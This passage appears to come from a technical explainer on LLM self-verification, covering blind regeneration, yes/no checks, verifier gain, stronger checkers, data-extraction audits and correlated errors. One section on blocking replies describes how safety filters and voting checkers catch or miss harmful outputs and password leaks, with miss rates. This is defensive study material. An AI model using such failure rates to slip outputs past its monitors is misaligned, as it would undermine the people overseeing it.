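| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% → 88.6% | 45.6% → 52.6% | 27.1% → 30.3% |

The first figure in each cell is for a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step working. The suggested answer was arbitrary, so the improvement must come from what the model did with it.

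Wu and Yao illustrate this with a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the model has to find the ball's price. A tempting answer is $0.10. If the model first tests $1 as the ball's price, it has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the pair $3, which is too much. By then it has written down both conditions and can use them to reach the right answer, $0.05.

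The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of writing more. Checking first made the output 46% longer on GSM8K, 37% longer on MATH500 and 22% longer on GPQA Diamond. Further tests suggest that the kind of reasoning matters too. With the same limited budget on MATH500, repeated rounds of checking and solving beat a majority vote, while rounds in which the model reread all its earlier reasoning did badly.

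Gemini 3 Pro also scored 94.9% on GPQA Diamond with the check-first prompt, making about 30% fewer errors with almost no extra output. But the test has only 198 questions, so the improvement is about four answers.

Extra steps can also introduce errors. In a problem about how many dozen eggs are needed to make an omelette every day for several weeks, one model correctly rejected the suggested answer, then counted the three eggs per omelette twice and got 21 dozen instead of 7. Wu and Yao found that such failures were more common in smaller models. The gains were also smaller on science questions, where a model may lack the necessary knowledge.

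This explanation applies only when the yes/no prompt has the model answer without working through the problem first. If the prompt asks for a worked solution before the verdict, the model can do the same calculations as when rewriting.

### Does it help to say "check", or to express doubt?

Prompts that ask a model to recheck its answer often also hint that the answer may be wrong. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2027) separated the instruction to check from the hint. The researchers generated 6,400 tasks with exact answers, such as tracking a changing list or planning a route, and gave them to six versions of small open models with different instructions. They collected 423,600 responses, including those from a test of reworded tasks.

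Adding doubt to a checking instruction changed accuracy by between −1.43 points (Qwen 2.5 7B) and +2.59 points (Phi 3.5 Mini). Three of the models gained accuracy and three lost it, although one loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

On tasks that didn't ask for written steps, the instruction to check raised Qwen's accuracy by 15.0 points, and adding doubt to that instruction raised it by only another 0.6. Doubt alone raised accuracy by 12.1 points, which would have been misleading without the separate conditions because it looks like a strong case for expressing doubt.

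The word "check" didn't reliably help either. Averaged over tasks with and without a request for written steps, it raised Qwen's accuracy by 7.7 points but changed the other models' accuracy by between −0.12 and +1.79 points. Qwen's average implies a gain of only about 0.4 points when the task already asked for written steps, so the instruction seems to have helped Qwen mainly by getting it to write out its steps.

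Results from a prompt that told the models to check but forbade visible steps also support this. Qwen's accuracy was 27 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to check, while the effect on the other models ranged from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 1.3.

All these instructions came before the model's first answer, so DoubtBench doesn't directly test a second call that checks a draft. Ahuja and colleagues also used only one wording for doubt and one for checking. Still, their results give little reason to expect either wording alone to expose errors.

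### A visible draft pulls the new version towards it

A visible draft can make the new version less independent. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this with questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B chose between two options and then answered again, with its first choice either visible or replaced by "xx". The second prompt could also include advice attributed to another model.

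Across all conditions, Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first choice, Gemma changed 85.0% of its answers with that choice hidden and 39.2% with it visible. With its first choice visible and no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

One possible explanation is that a model relies more on text in the prompt than on facts it has to recall. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed only 17.2% of its answers when the prompt included its first choice, compared with 33.2% when it didn't. But the difference disappeared when the prompt attributed that choice to another model.

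Gemma could correct a wrong draft instead of just copying it. In a very easy task about which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time. But a visible draft probably makes correction less likely when the model is unsure.

These figures measure how often answers changed, not whether they improved. Some changes with the answer hidden were due to random sampling, and the models only had to pick an option. Srivatsa and colleagues describe the same problem in longer work, where Qwen2.5-72B-Math often copied the student's error into its "corrected" solution, then made further false steps to reach the reference answer. In one example, it could solve the copied step correctly when given only the problem. On the school-level problems, its accuracy at finding the first error fell from 45.0% to 19.1% when it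 used these faulty corrections.

Even hiding only the earlier reasoning may help. Wu and Yao had Llama 3.1 8B write programs in two calls. In one method, the second call included the model's first answer and its reasoning. In the other, the second call included only the answer, which the model checked before solving the problem again.

| Task | One call | Second call sees answer and reasoning | Second call sees answer only |
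|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 81.1% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 56.8% | 56.2% | 61.5% |
| API-Bank Level 1 (calling software tools) | 55.1% | 63.9% | 64.0% |

The two methods scored almost the same on API-Bank Level 1, where the reasoning was short and hiding it removed little. Their prompts also differed in other ways, so the old reasoning may not explain the whole gap on the programming tasks. Blind regeneration also hides the answer, as in Chain-of-Verification, where the model answered its verification questions without the draft in its prompt.

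### Repairing an error without finding it

If models are better at producing correct work than at finding faults in it, their answers should improve when someone else points out the fault. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, using 2,186 solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model. The tasks included sorting words, simple arithmetic and tracking objects as people swap them. In one solution, the model drops a word while sorting a list of four.

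People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best model, answered yes or no for each step and correctly located the first mistake, or reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. More written reasoning doesn't reliably make a model better at finding errors. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about every step, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 90.7% on tracking objects but fell from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction, and its overall score dropped to 43.4%.

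To test repair separately, Tyen and colleagues cut each faulty solution just before the first wrong step. PaLM 2 then produced up to eight new versions of that step until one differed from the original, and continued from there. As a comparison, the researchers repeated the process from a random place. The table treats their results as recovery and harm rates and adds the break-even points:

| Task | Recovery / harm, true location | Break-even | Recovery / harm, random location | Break-even |
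|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% / 11.1% | 68% | 11.8% / 15.6% | 43% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% / 6.7% | 87% | 20.4% / 6.7% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% / 11.4% | 76% | 21.6% / 13.3% | 62% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% / 0% | 100% | 10.6% / 8.9% | 54% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% / 6.8% | 73% | 5.2% / 15.9% | 24% |

Knowing the error's location greatly increased the number of repairs and usually reduced the damage to correct answers. PaLM 2 still failed to repair more than half of the wrong answers on every task, so "can correct them" somewhat overstates the result. The harm rates are rough because most tasks had only 45 correct answers. Besides pointing to the error, the procedure removed the faulty step and pushed the model to write something different.

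A restart from a random step keeps any error made before that step, but a full rewrite goes over every step again, so it can repair an error that the model never found. Srivatsa and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that a model's ability to solve a problem had little to do with its ability to find the error in a student's solution.

Regenerating a solution can also introduce errors, because the model must redo the steps that were right. Suppose a solution has ten correct steps and the model has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong when it rewrites it. The chance of at least one new error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the original error has been located, the model can keep the steps before it and rewrite only the rest. If it hasn't, the extra call may be better used to generate another independent answer for a majority vote.

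### What this means for the invoice

A yes/no check that relies on matching digits would accept the draft, because its wrong amount, 1,440.00, also appears on the invoice. Writing the amount again makes the model choose a figure, but a prompt that asks only for five fields leaves little room for working. A better version would ask for the relevant figures first and leave out the draft:

```
Here is an invoice.
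(invoice text)
First write down the total, anything the customer has already
paid, and the balance still owed.
Then write the record with all five fields.
```

Leaving out the draft seems sensible even though the prompt contains the whole invoice, because Gemma stuck to its own answers when it could see them, even if the prompt also contained all the latitudes it needed. If the prompt must include the draft, presenting it as someone else's work may make the model less likely to stick to it, though Kumaran and colleagues tested this only with a choice between two options.

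Asking for the three figures would probably improve a yes/no prompt too, because the model would have to write down the deposit before answering. Adding "I'm not sure this record is right" is much less likely to help.

Neither prompt will help if the model takes "amount to pay" to mean the invoice total. It would then write 1,440.00 again, and the two records would match.

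## When is a yes/no question the better check?

A different model may not make the same mistake, such as treating "amount to pay" as the invoice total. If it answers only yes or no, it can flag the wrong record without introducing errors into the correct ones.

### Trying again until the checker accepts

A verdict repairs nothing by itself, but a system can use it to decide when to try again. In *rejection sampling*, one model keeps answering a question until the checker accepts an answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit with *verifier gain*:

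verifier gain = precision − accuracy of a single answer

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Each rejection leads to another attempt with the same probabilities, so the chance that the finally accepted answer is correct equals the precision. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoice drafts, 80% of all drafts were correct, and about 85% of the accepted ones were. Rejection sampling would raise accuracy across all the records to about 85% and leave no rejected records for a clerk.

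This calculation treats all questions as equally hard, which can make the gain look too large. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. A checker that accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones has a precision of 67%, so the verifier gain is 17 points. But accuracy stays at 50%, because every new answer to a hard question is also wrong, and the checker eventually accepts one.

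Lu and colleagues tried rejection sampling on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher verifier gain tended to improve more in practice. Verifier gain is therefore useful for comparing checkers, even if it overstates the improvement from each one.

### Does it matter whose answers a model checks?

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions. The checkers reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The main comparison covers the 21 models that were trained further after learning to predict text. Their verifier gain was smallest on their own answers, larger on answers from other models in the same family, and largest on answers from models in other families.

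Models that were better at answering questions accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

The ordering may arise partly because a strong model makes few errors, and verifier gain can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model checks other families, many of the answers come from much weaker models, which make more errors. The few errors a strong model does make are also likely to be hard to detect, which would raise its false acceptance rate when it checks itself. The results favour using a different model as the checker, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from using a different model rather than from these other factors.

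School and competition mathematics, Sudoku and SAT problems gained the most from checking. Checking a finished Sudoku against the rules is much faster than solving it. Questions about science or everyday facts gained less, because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. Matrix multiplication, which has no similar shortcut for checking, also gained less.

Some models may gain little from a separate self-check because they already check while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases suggest that a model is checking its work, but they don't prove it.

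### A stronger checker

Checking can help or do harm, depending on the checker. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers agreed, the system kept that answer. Otherwise, it gave a checker one solution for each different answer, without the vote counts.

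The checker had to quote the facts each solution relied on, test its assumptions and call it sound or flawed. A fixed rule then chose an answer from a solution called sound, or kept the most frequent answer if the checker called none sound. The researchers tried two checkers, the model that had written the solutions and gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI. They also let gpt-oss-120b reason freely and name the best answer instead of following these steps.

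| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Same model checks, structured form | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, structured form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, free-form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Best possible choice among the four answers | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

With the structured form of the prompt, the stronger checker added 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points to the majority vote. The models that checked their own solutions with the same prompt lost 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, although the 2.2-point loss could be due to chance.

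Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to select, since the researchers accepted only those it solved correctly. On the original problems, it still added 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

The self-checks often failed even though the model looked at the right evidence. In one problem, each mowing of a lawn after the first four earned $4. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing.

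### How strong must a verdict be?

The number of votes is already evidence, so a verdict has to be strong enough to outweigh it. Agrawal and colleagues measure the strength of a "sound" verdict with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the checker approves correct and wrong answers:

likelihood ratio = (1 − false alarm rate) / false acceptance rate

A checker's approval multiplies the *odds* that an answer is correct, meaning the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The multiplier is the rate at which the checker approves correct answers divided by the rate at which it approves wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, this ratio is 1 and approval doesn't change the odds.

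On GSM8K problems set aside for development, answers with three of the four votes were right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5), and answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11). Approval therefore justifies choosing a one-vote answer over a three-vote answer only if it multiplies the one-vote answer's odds by more than about 32.

When the models checked themselves, approval had a ratio of 1.6, which raises the odds of a one-vote answer from 0.11 to about 0.17, far below 3.5. Even if the model also calls the majority answer flawed, the combined ratio is at most 2.3. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b was 47.5, which raises the odds to about 5. Most of its successful changes were in easier cases, where no answer had three votes or the vote was tied, and any ratio above 1 is enough to break a tie.

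A checker with a high ratio still helps little if it rarely approves anything. On JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 48.9 with the structured form but added only 3.5 points. It approved just 25% of the correct solutions, compared with 86.7% on GSM8K and 60.8% on MATH-500.

The free-form version scored higher on all three sets, by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points. Agrawal and colleagues had expected the quotations and conditions to make the checker more reliable, and they couldn't establish why it became so unlikely to approve harder solutions. Loosening the rule for reading its verdicts didn't help. The form did help label the type of error on GSM8K, but a company that only wants the best answer would do better to let the checker reason freely.

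The researchers didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b would do if it answered the original problems itself, and it might have beaten every method in the table. If so, the main reason to use it only as a checker would be to save on the cost of running it. On GSM8K, the small models agreed on 74% of problems, so the system needed the larger model for only about a quarter, but on JEEBench it needed the larger model for 90%.

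### Checking a record against its source

Data extraction seems well suited to a yes/no question, because the checker can compare a record with the text instead of relying on memory. Polak and Morgan built this kind of check into ChatExtract, a method for collecting data on the properties of materials (*Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, 2023).

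The model first decides whether a sentence contains the property. If the sentence has several values, the model puts each material, value and unit in a table. It then answers yes/no questions about the entries. The questions are worded to suggest that the table may contain mistakes. If the model answers "no" to any question, the software discards the sentence.

The main test used *bulk modulus*, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. The follow-up questions raised GPT-4's precision from 42.7% to 90.8% but lowered its *recall*, the share of true data points that it found, from 98.9% to 87.7%. The test contained 179 true data points, so these figures imply that the questions removed about 220 of 240 false entries (a catch rate of about 93%) and about 20 of 177 true ones (a false alarm rate of about 11%).

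Nearly all the false entries came from passages that didn't give a bulk modulus. When a passage contained several values, GPT-4's precision was already 99.2% without the questions, and adding them cut recall from 98.4% to 82.7%.

ChatExtract is therefore good evidence for asking whether a value is in the text, but much weaker evidence for asking whether the model chose the right one. On invoices, asking whether a value is in the text might catch an invented due date, but it could easily miss the wrong amount in our draft, because 1,440.00 appears on the invoice. Polak and Morgan also didn't compare the questions with a rewrite, and their models date from 2023.

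*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, in which GPT-5.6 Luna extracted experiments on breaking down PET, a common plastic, for recycling. For each record, a second model, gpt-oss-120b, read the full paper, accepted or rejected the record, and proposed corrections that cited the relevant passages.

People agreed with the checker's verdict on 96 of 112 records, or 85.7%. This probably understates its accuracy on ordinary records, because the sample included every case where it disagreed with a simpler text-matching program. People reviewed 49 of the 233 records that both the checker and the program had accepted, and all 49 were right. If the rest were right too, the checker's verdict was correct on about 95% of all 296 records.

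The checker's rejections were less reliable. The published counts imply that people found 8 of the 12 records rejected by both the model and the program acceptable. Corrections help because they show a reviewer what the checker objected to. Of 120 proposed corrections that people reviewed, 59 fixed a real error, 57 replaced a valid entry with another valid one, and 4 were wrong.

The checker later accepted 67.5% of 3,942 records as written. Most of its corrections were to amounts, especially of catalyst and solvent. Papers often give these amounts once in the text and then list only ratios in a table, so the extractor has to combine information from two places, as with the total and the deposit on our invoice. A capable checker with the whole document can apparently find such errors.

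A yes/no check can't catch an experiment that the extractor left out, because there is no record to check. Running the extraction again might find it.

### Ranking several drafts

A system may need to pick the best of several drafts. One-word verdicts don't help if the checker accepts every draft. P(True) gives a finer score by using the probability the model assigns to the word "true". *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a scale with up to 20 levels.

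Normally, a model that rates a draft from 1 to 5 outputs the most likely score, and the other probabilities are lost. Kwok and colleagues use all of them to calculate an expected score:

expected score = sum over all levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

Suppose a checker gives one draft a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another draft 90% and 10%. Both drafts get a 5 if the software keeps only the most likely score. Their expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second draft ranks higher if the software uses those instead.

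The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that models carry out by typing commands. With ordinary scores, 26.7% of the comparisons were ties. With expected scores, there were no ties, and the model ranked the successful attempt higher 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16. It took about 16 evaluations with ordinary scores to match one with expected scores.

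Some of the ties became wrong rankings, as one pair of attempts shows. In 100 repetitions, the results were as follows:

| Method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would have put the correct attempt first about 56 times, so the fair baseline for 69 and 77 is 56. The improvement is still clear. The probabilities contained useful information that the most likely score left out.

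Asking separately whether an attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and ran without errors also helped a little. Each question alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and combining them gave 78.3%.

For the final test, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a much older and weaker model than GPT-5.5, so a checker doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it checks. But it had the advantage of many repeated evaluations, since each comparison averaged eight on each of the three questions.

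Probabilities for only two words can be too coarse. In tests on videos of robots, a score based on the probability of "true" often reached 1.0 almost immediately, even when the robot later failed. The expected score on a 20-level scale tracked the robots' progress much more closely.

Calculating expected scores requires access to the model's probabilities, which some services hide, although Kwok and colleagues describe a workaround. Their tests concern ranking, so a company that wants to accept every draft above a fixed score would still have to choose the cut-off using drafts that people have already checked.

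### Blocking a reply

A yes/no question can be the better check when nobody needs a corrected version. If a chatbot writes something dangerous or reveals a password, the system can withhold the reply. The checker often doesn't need to know a right answer, because the evidence of the problem is in the reply itself.

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, tested a filter that asks a model whether a reply contains harmful content, yes or no. They used 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of two models. The first figure in the table is for prompts with the question before the reply, and the second is for prompts with the question after the reply.

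| Filter | Replies from | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 4% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 4% → 2% | 42% → 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | 0% → 0% | 80% → 38% |

These miss rates are far lower than those for most errors of fact or reasoning, even when the models checked their own replies. But the sets were small, and the researchers picked clearly harmful replies from Llama 2 by hand. Even with no misses among 50 replies, the true miss rate could be about 6%.

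False alarms matter more in practice than they appear to in the table, because most replies are harmless. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks 9% of harmless replies will block about 90 of them for each harmful one it stops. Putting the question after the reply is an easy improvement, since it greatly reduced Llama 2's false alarms without increasing misses.

More recent work combines the filter with new attempts. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (September 2026), Watts and Sokol tested a customer-service bot that had instructions to keep a password secret. Several copies of a model voted on each reply, and the bot wrote a new one if too few approved. Both the bot and the checkers were versions of GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

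In a first sample, individual checkers approved 18% of the leaks and 95% of the safe replies. In the full test, six checkers voted on each reply. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, although its predicted failure rates match a threshold of three. The bot wrote 1,137 replies before the checkers had accepted 1,000:

| | Safe replies | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 968 | 32 |
| Rejected | 1 | 136 |

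About 15% of all the bot's replies contained a leak, compared with 3.2% of the replies the checkers accepted. Compared with a single checker, the vote nearly eliminated false alarms but still let through 19% of the leaks. Most of the checkers probably missed some of the same leaks, so extra votes didn't help.

Watts and Sokol estimate that enough checkers could lower the failure rate to one in a trillion, at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply. For this to work, the checkers would have to approve some safe reply more often than any unsafe one, and no one can test every possible reply to confirm that they do.

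Repairing a response is also an alternative to blocking it. *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the filter from *LLM Self Defense* with a method that stops a leak while the model is still writing. A small classifier reads the model's activations at each token. If it detects a leak, the software removes the latest tokens before the user sees them and prompts the model to continue safely from that point.

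They tested four open models on requests for private details in the prompt's examples, personal attributes a model could guess from someone's comments, and information from earlier conversations. The first three columns measure leakage, so lower is better. The last column measures performance on legitimate requests that use the examples, so higher is better.

| Method | Private examples | Personal attributes | Earlier conversations | Legitimate requests |
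|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.3 | 45.0 | 28.8 | 43.4 |
| Yes/no filter | 18.1 | 22.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| Detection and repair | 7.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 42.0 |

The filter cut leakage by half or more, but performance on legitimate requests fell by two-thirds. A general question about harm may be a poor test for privacy, because the same detail can be a proper answer to one person and a leak to another. The filter can also only check the complete reply, which is a problem for chatbots that show text as they write it.

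Detection and repair did better on every measure, so blocking isn't always the best response to a leak. But the two methods also detect leaks differently. The classifier was about 97% accurate on these kinds of leak, and it might have worked nearly as well if the system had refused to continue.

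## When do both checks fail?

Both checks fail when the second call repeats the mistake in the draft, for example by again taking "amount to pay" to mean the invoice total. The two calls then agree, which can make the wrong figure look more reliable.

### How correlation weakens a second call

Suppose a model gets the amount wrong on 20% of invoices, and the company checks it with blind regeneration. For simplicity, assume that each invoice has only one tempting wrong amount, so two wrong versions always match. Let e be the error rate and c the correlation between errors in the two versions. A correlation of 0 means that an error in one version makes an error in the other no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that both versions are always right or wrong together. Then:

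chance that the new version repeats an error = e + c × (1 − e)

catch rate = (1 − e) × (1 − c)

false alarm rate = e × (1 − c)

For 1,000 drafts, 200 of them wrong, this gives:

| Correlation | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts missed | Correct drafts flagged | Accuracy of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 32 | 168 | 32 | 82% |
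| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

The same figures apply to a yes/no check if the checker works out the amount itself and accepts any draft that matches.

Extra calls catch only the errors that the model doesn't repeat every time. Suppose the model always makes the same mistake on 100 of the 200 wrong drafts, and has a 20% chance of repeating its mistake on each of the others. One new version catches 80 errors, two catch 96 and three catch about 99, but no number of calls catches the first 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly warns that majority votes can reinforce an error when the samples share a misconception.

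### Facts the model learned wrongly, or never learned

A model that never learned a fact may guess, and its guesses often vary. Blind regeneration can then reveal that the fact is missing, but the new version is just another guess. If the model learned the fact wrongly, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted these repeated errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer to a science or trivia question, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

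Tan and colleagues then tested ways of detecting both kinds of error. One was P(True), the probability-based version of the yes/no check. Another, *semantic entropy*, measures how much the meaning of the sampled answers varies, so it works like blind regeneration with many samples. The table gives the AUROC on trivia questions, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Model | P(True), varying errors | P(True), self-consistent errors | Semantic entropy, varying errors | Semantic entropy, self-consistent errors |
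|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Sampling was better at finding errors that varied between samples, but useless for self-consistent ones, because the researchers selected those errors by requiring the samples to agree. Some scores are below 0.5 because a few correct answers did vary, which made them look more suspicious than the self-consistent errors.

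The yes/no question still worked somewhat on the trivia, but on science questions its AUROC for self-consistent errors was only 0.53 to 0.66. Tan and colleagues don't know what causes these errors, but suggest they may come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

### Medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both checks with six small open models and five sets of questions about medical images, such as which organ or disease an image shows. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh context, judged whether its answer was correct. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the model could not write out its reasoning first.

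On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The published averages imply that they also rejected about 19% of their correct ones.

To find out whether the models were lenient only towards themselves, the researchers had every model judge all 20,394 wrong answers from the six models, without naming the model behind each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six models still accepted their own errors more readily than those of others. A model's odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was its own. At those ratios, a checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

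| Model | Odds ratio for own errors | Wrong answers accepted, plain yes/no check | Wrong answers accepted, with the remedy described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 | 56.5% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | 86.9% | 55.3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 46.4% | 37.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | 77.4% | 51.8% |
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 | 66.8% | 27.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 | 91.9% | 67.0% |

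A general preference for its own answers could also make a model accept its own errors. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers on average. But the difference was clear in only three of the six models, so a general preference may explain part of the result. Another likely cause is that a model often doesn't know the answers to the questions it got wrong, as with Gemma on the trivia questions.

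Even when the models answered again without seeing the draft, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% became correct. Used as a check, this blind regeneration accepted about 90% of wrong answers, so it did worse than the yes/no question. In at least one of these tests, though, the model answered again at temperature 0 with its original prompt, which makes a repeat very likely. Sampling at a higher temperature might have exposed more errors.

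Errors also persisted through repeated rounds. In a five-round loop, the model received the checker's verdict and explanation and then answered again. Depending on the question set, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the checker, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Across all questions in a matched test, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

### Contrast, measure, bind

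Jin and colleagues argue that the checker needs evidence that would look different if the draft were wrong. They tested this with questions about whether an object was left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. Without the object's coordinates, the models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. Adding the coordinate for the relevant direction raised this to 57%, while adding the other coordinate lowered it to 44%. Even 57% is low when the prompt contains the number that settles the question, so these models seem to have trouble using evidence as well as finding it.

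The researchers' remedy, MirageCheck, rechecks answers that the yes/no check has accepted. In an invented example, one side of a chest X-ray is white, and the draft blames fluid around the lung:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the draft. This time it says that the lung has collapsed.
2. In the *contrast* step, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "Has the windpipe moved towards the white side or away from it?"
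3. In the *measure* step, a fresh call sees the image and this question, but neither answer. It reports that the windpipe has moved towards the white side.
4. In the *bind* step, another call sees this report and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was the draft. Fluid would push the windpipe away and a collapsed lung would pull it closer, so the call picks the collapsed lung.

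The system withdraws its acceptance because the report doesn't support the draft. It uses the second answer only as a hint about what to look for, not as a vote.

With this method, the models accepted 44.8% of wrong answers on average, 14.6 points lower than with the strongest alternative, in which the model writes down what it sees before it reads the draft. (The paper's results by dataset imply a larger reduction, about 19 points.) But the published averages imply that the false alarm rate rose from about 19% with the plain yes/no check to about 36%.

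The results on one set of questions, PMC-VQA, show that the method does more than make the checker stricter:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain yes/no check | 72.5% | 14.8% |
| Yes/no check, then reject if a blind second answer differs | 64.9% | 18.7% |
| Yes/no check, then contrast, measure and bind | 40.3% | 31.4% |

Rejecting accepted answers at random until only 40.3% of the wrong ones remained would also have rejected about 53% of the correct ones. Hiding the answers during the measure step seems to help too, since revealing them in a separate test raised false acceptance by 3 points.

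The method needs about nine calls per question. Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote of nine ordinary verdicts. On two sets of questions, the vote accepted 76.0% of wrong answers and their method accepted 55.8%. But the verdicts were also generated at temperature 0, so the comparison doesn't show how well nine varied verdicts would work.

MirageCheck prevented the five-round loop from making the answers worse but hardly improved them. Accuracy stayed at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started.

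### Puzzles and plans

Researchers can study self-checking more precisely on puzzles, because a program can check every answer. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour.
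- **Blocksworld:** plan how to restack a set of blocks.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of planning problem with disguised names for the actions.

In one version, GPT-4 criticised its own answer and tried again until it accepted one, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a program checked each answer and reported the first error. In a third, the program gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original problem again until the program accepted an answer, for up to 15 attempts.

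| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports first error | Program only accepts or rejects, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four tasks, while the program's checks raised it on all of them. An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), also found that GPT-4 produced worse plans with self-critique than with an external verifier.

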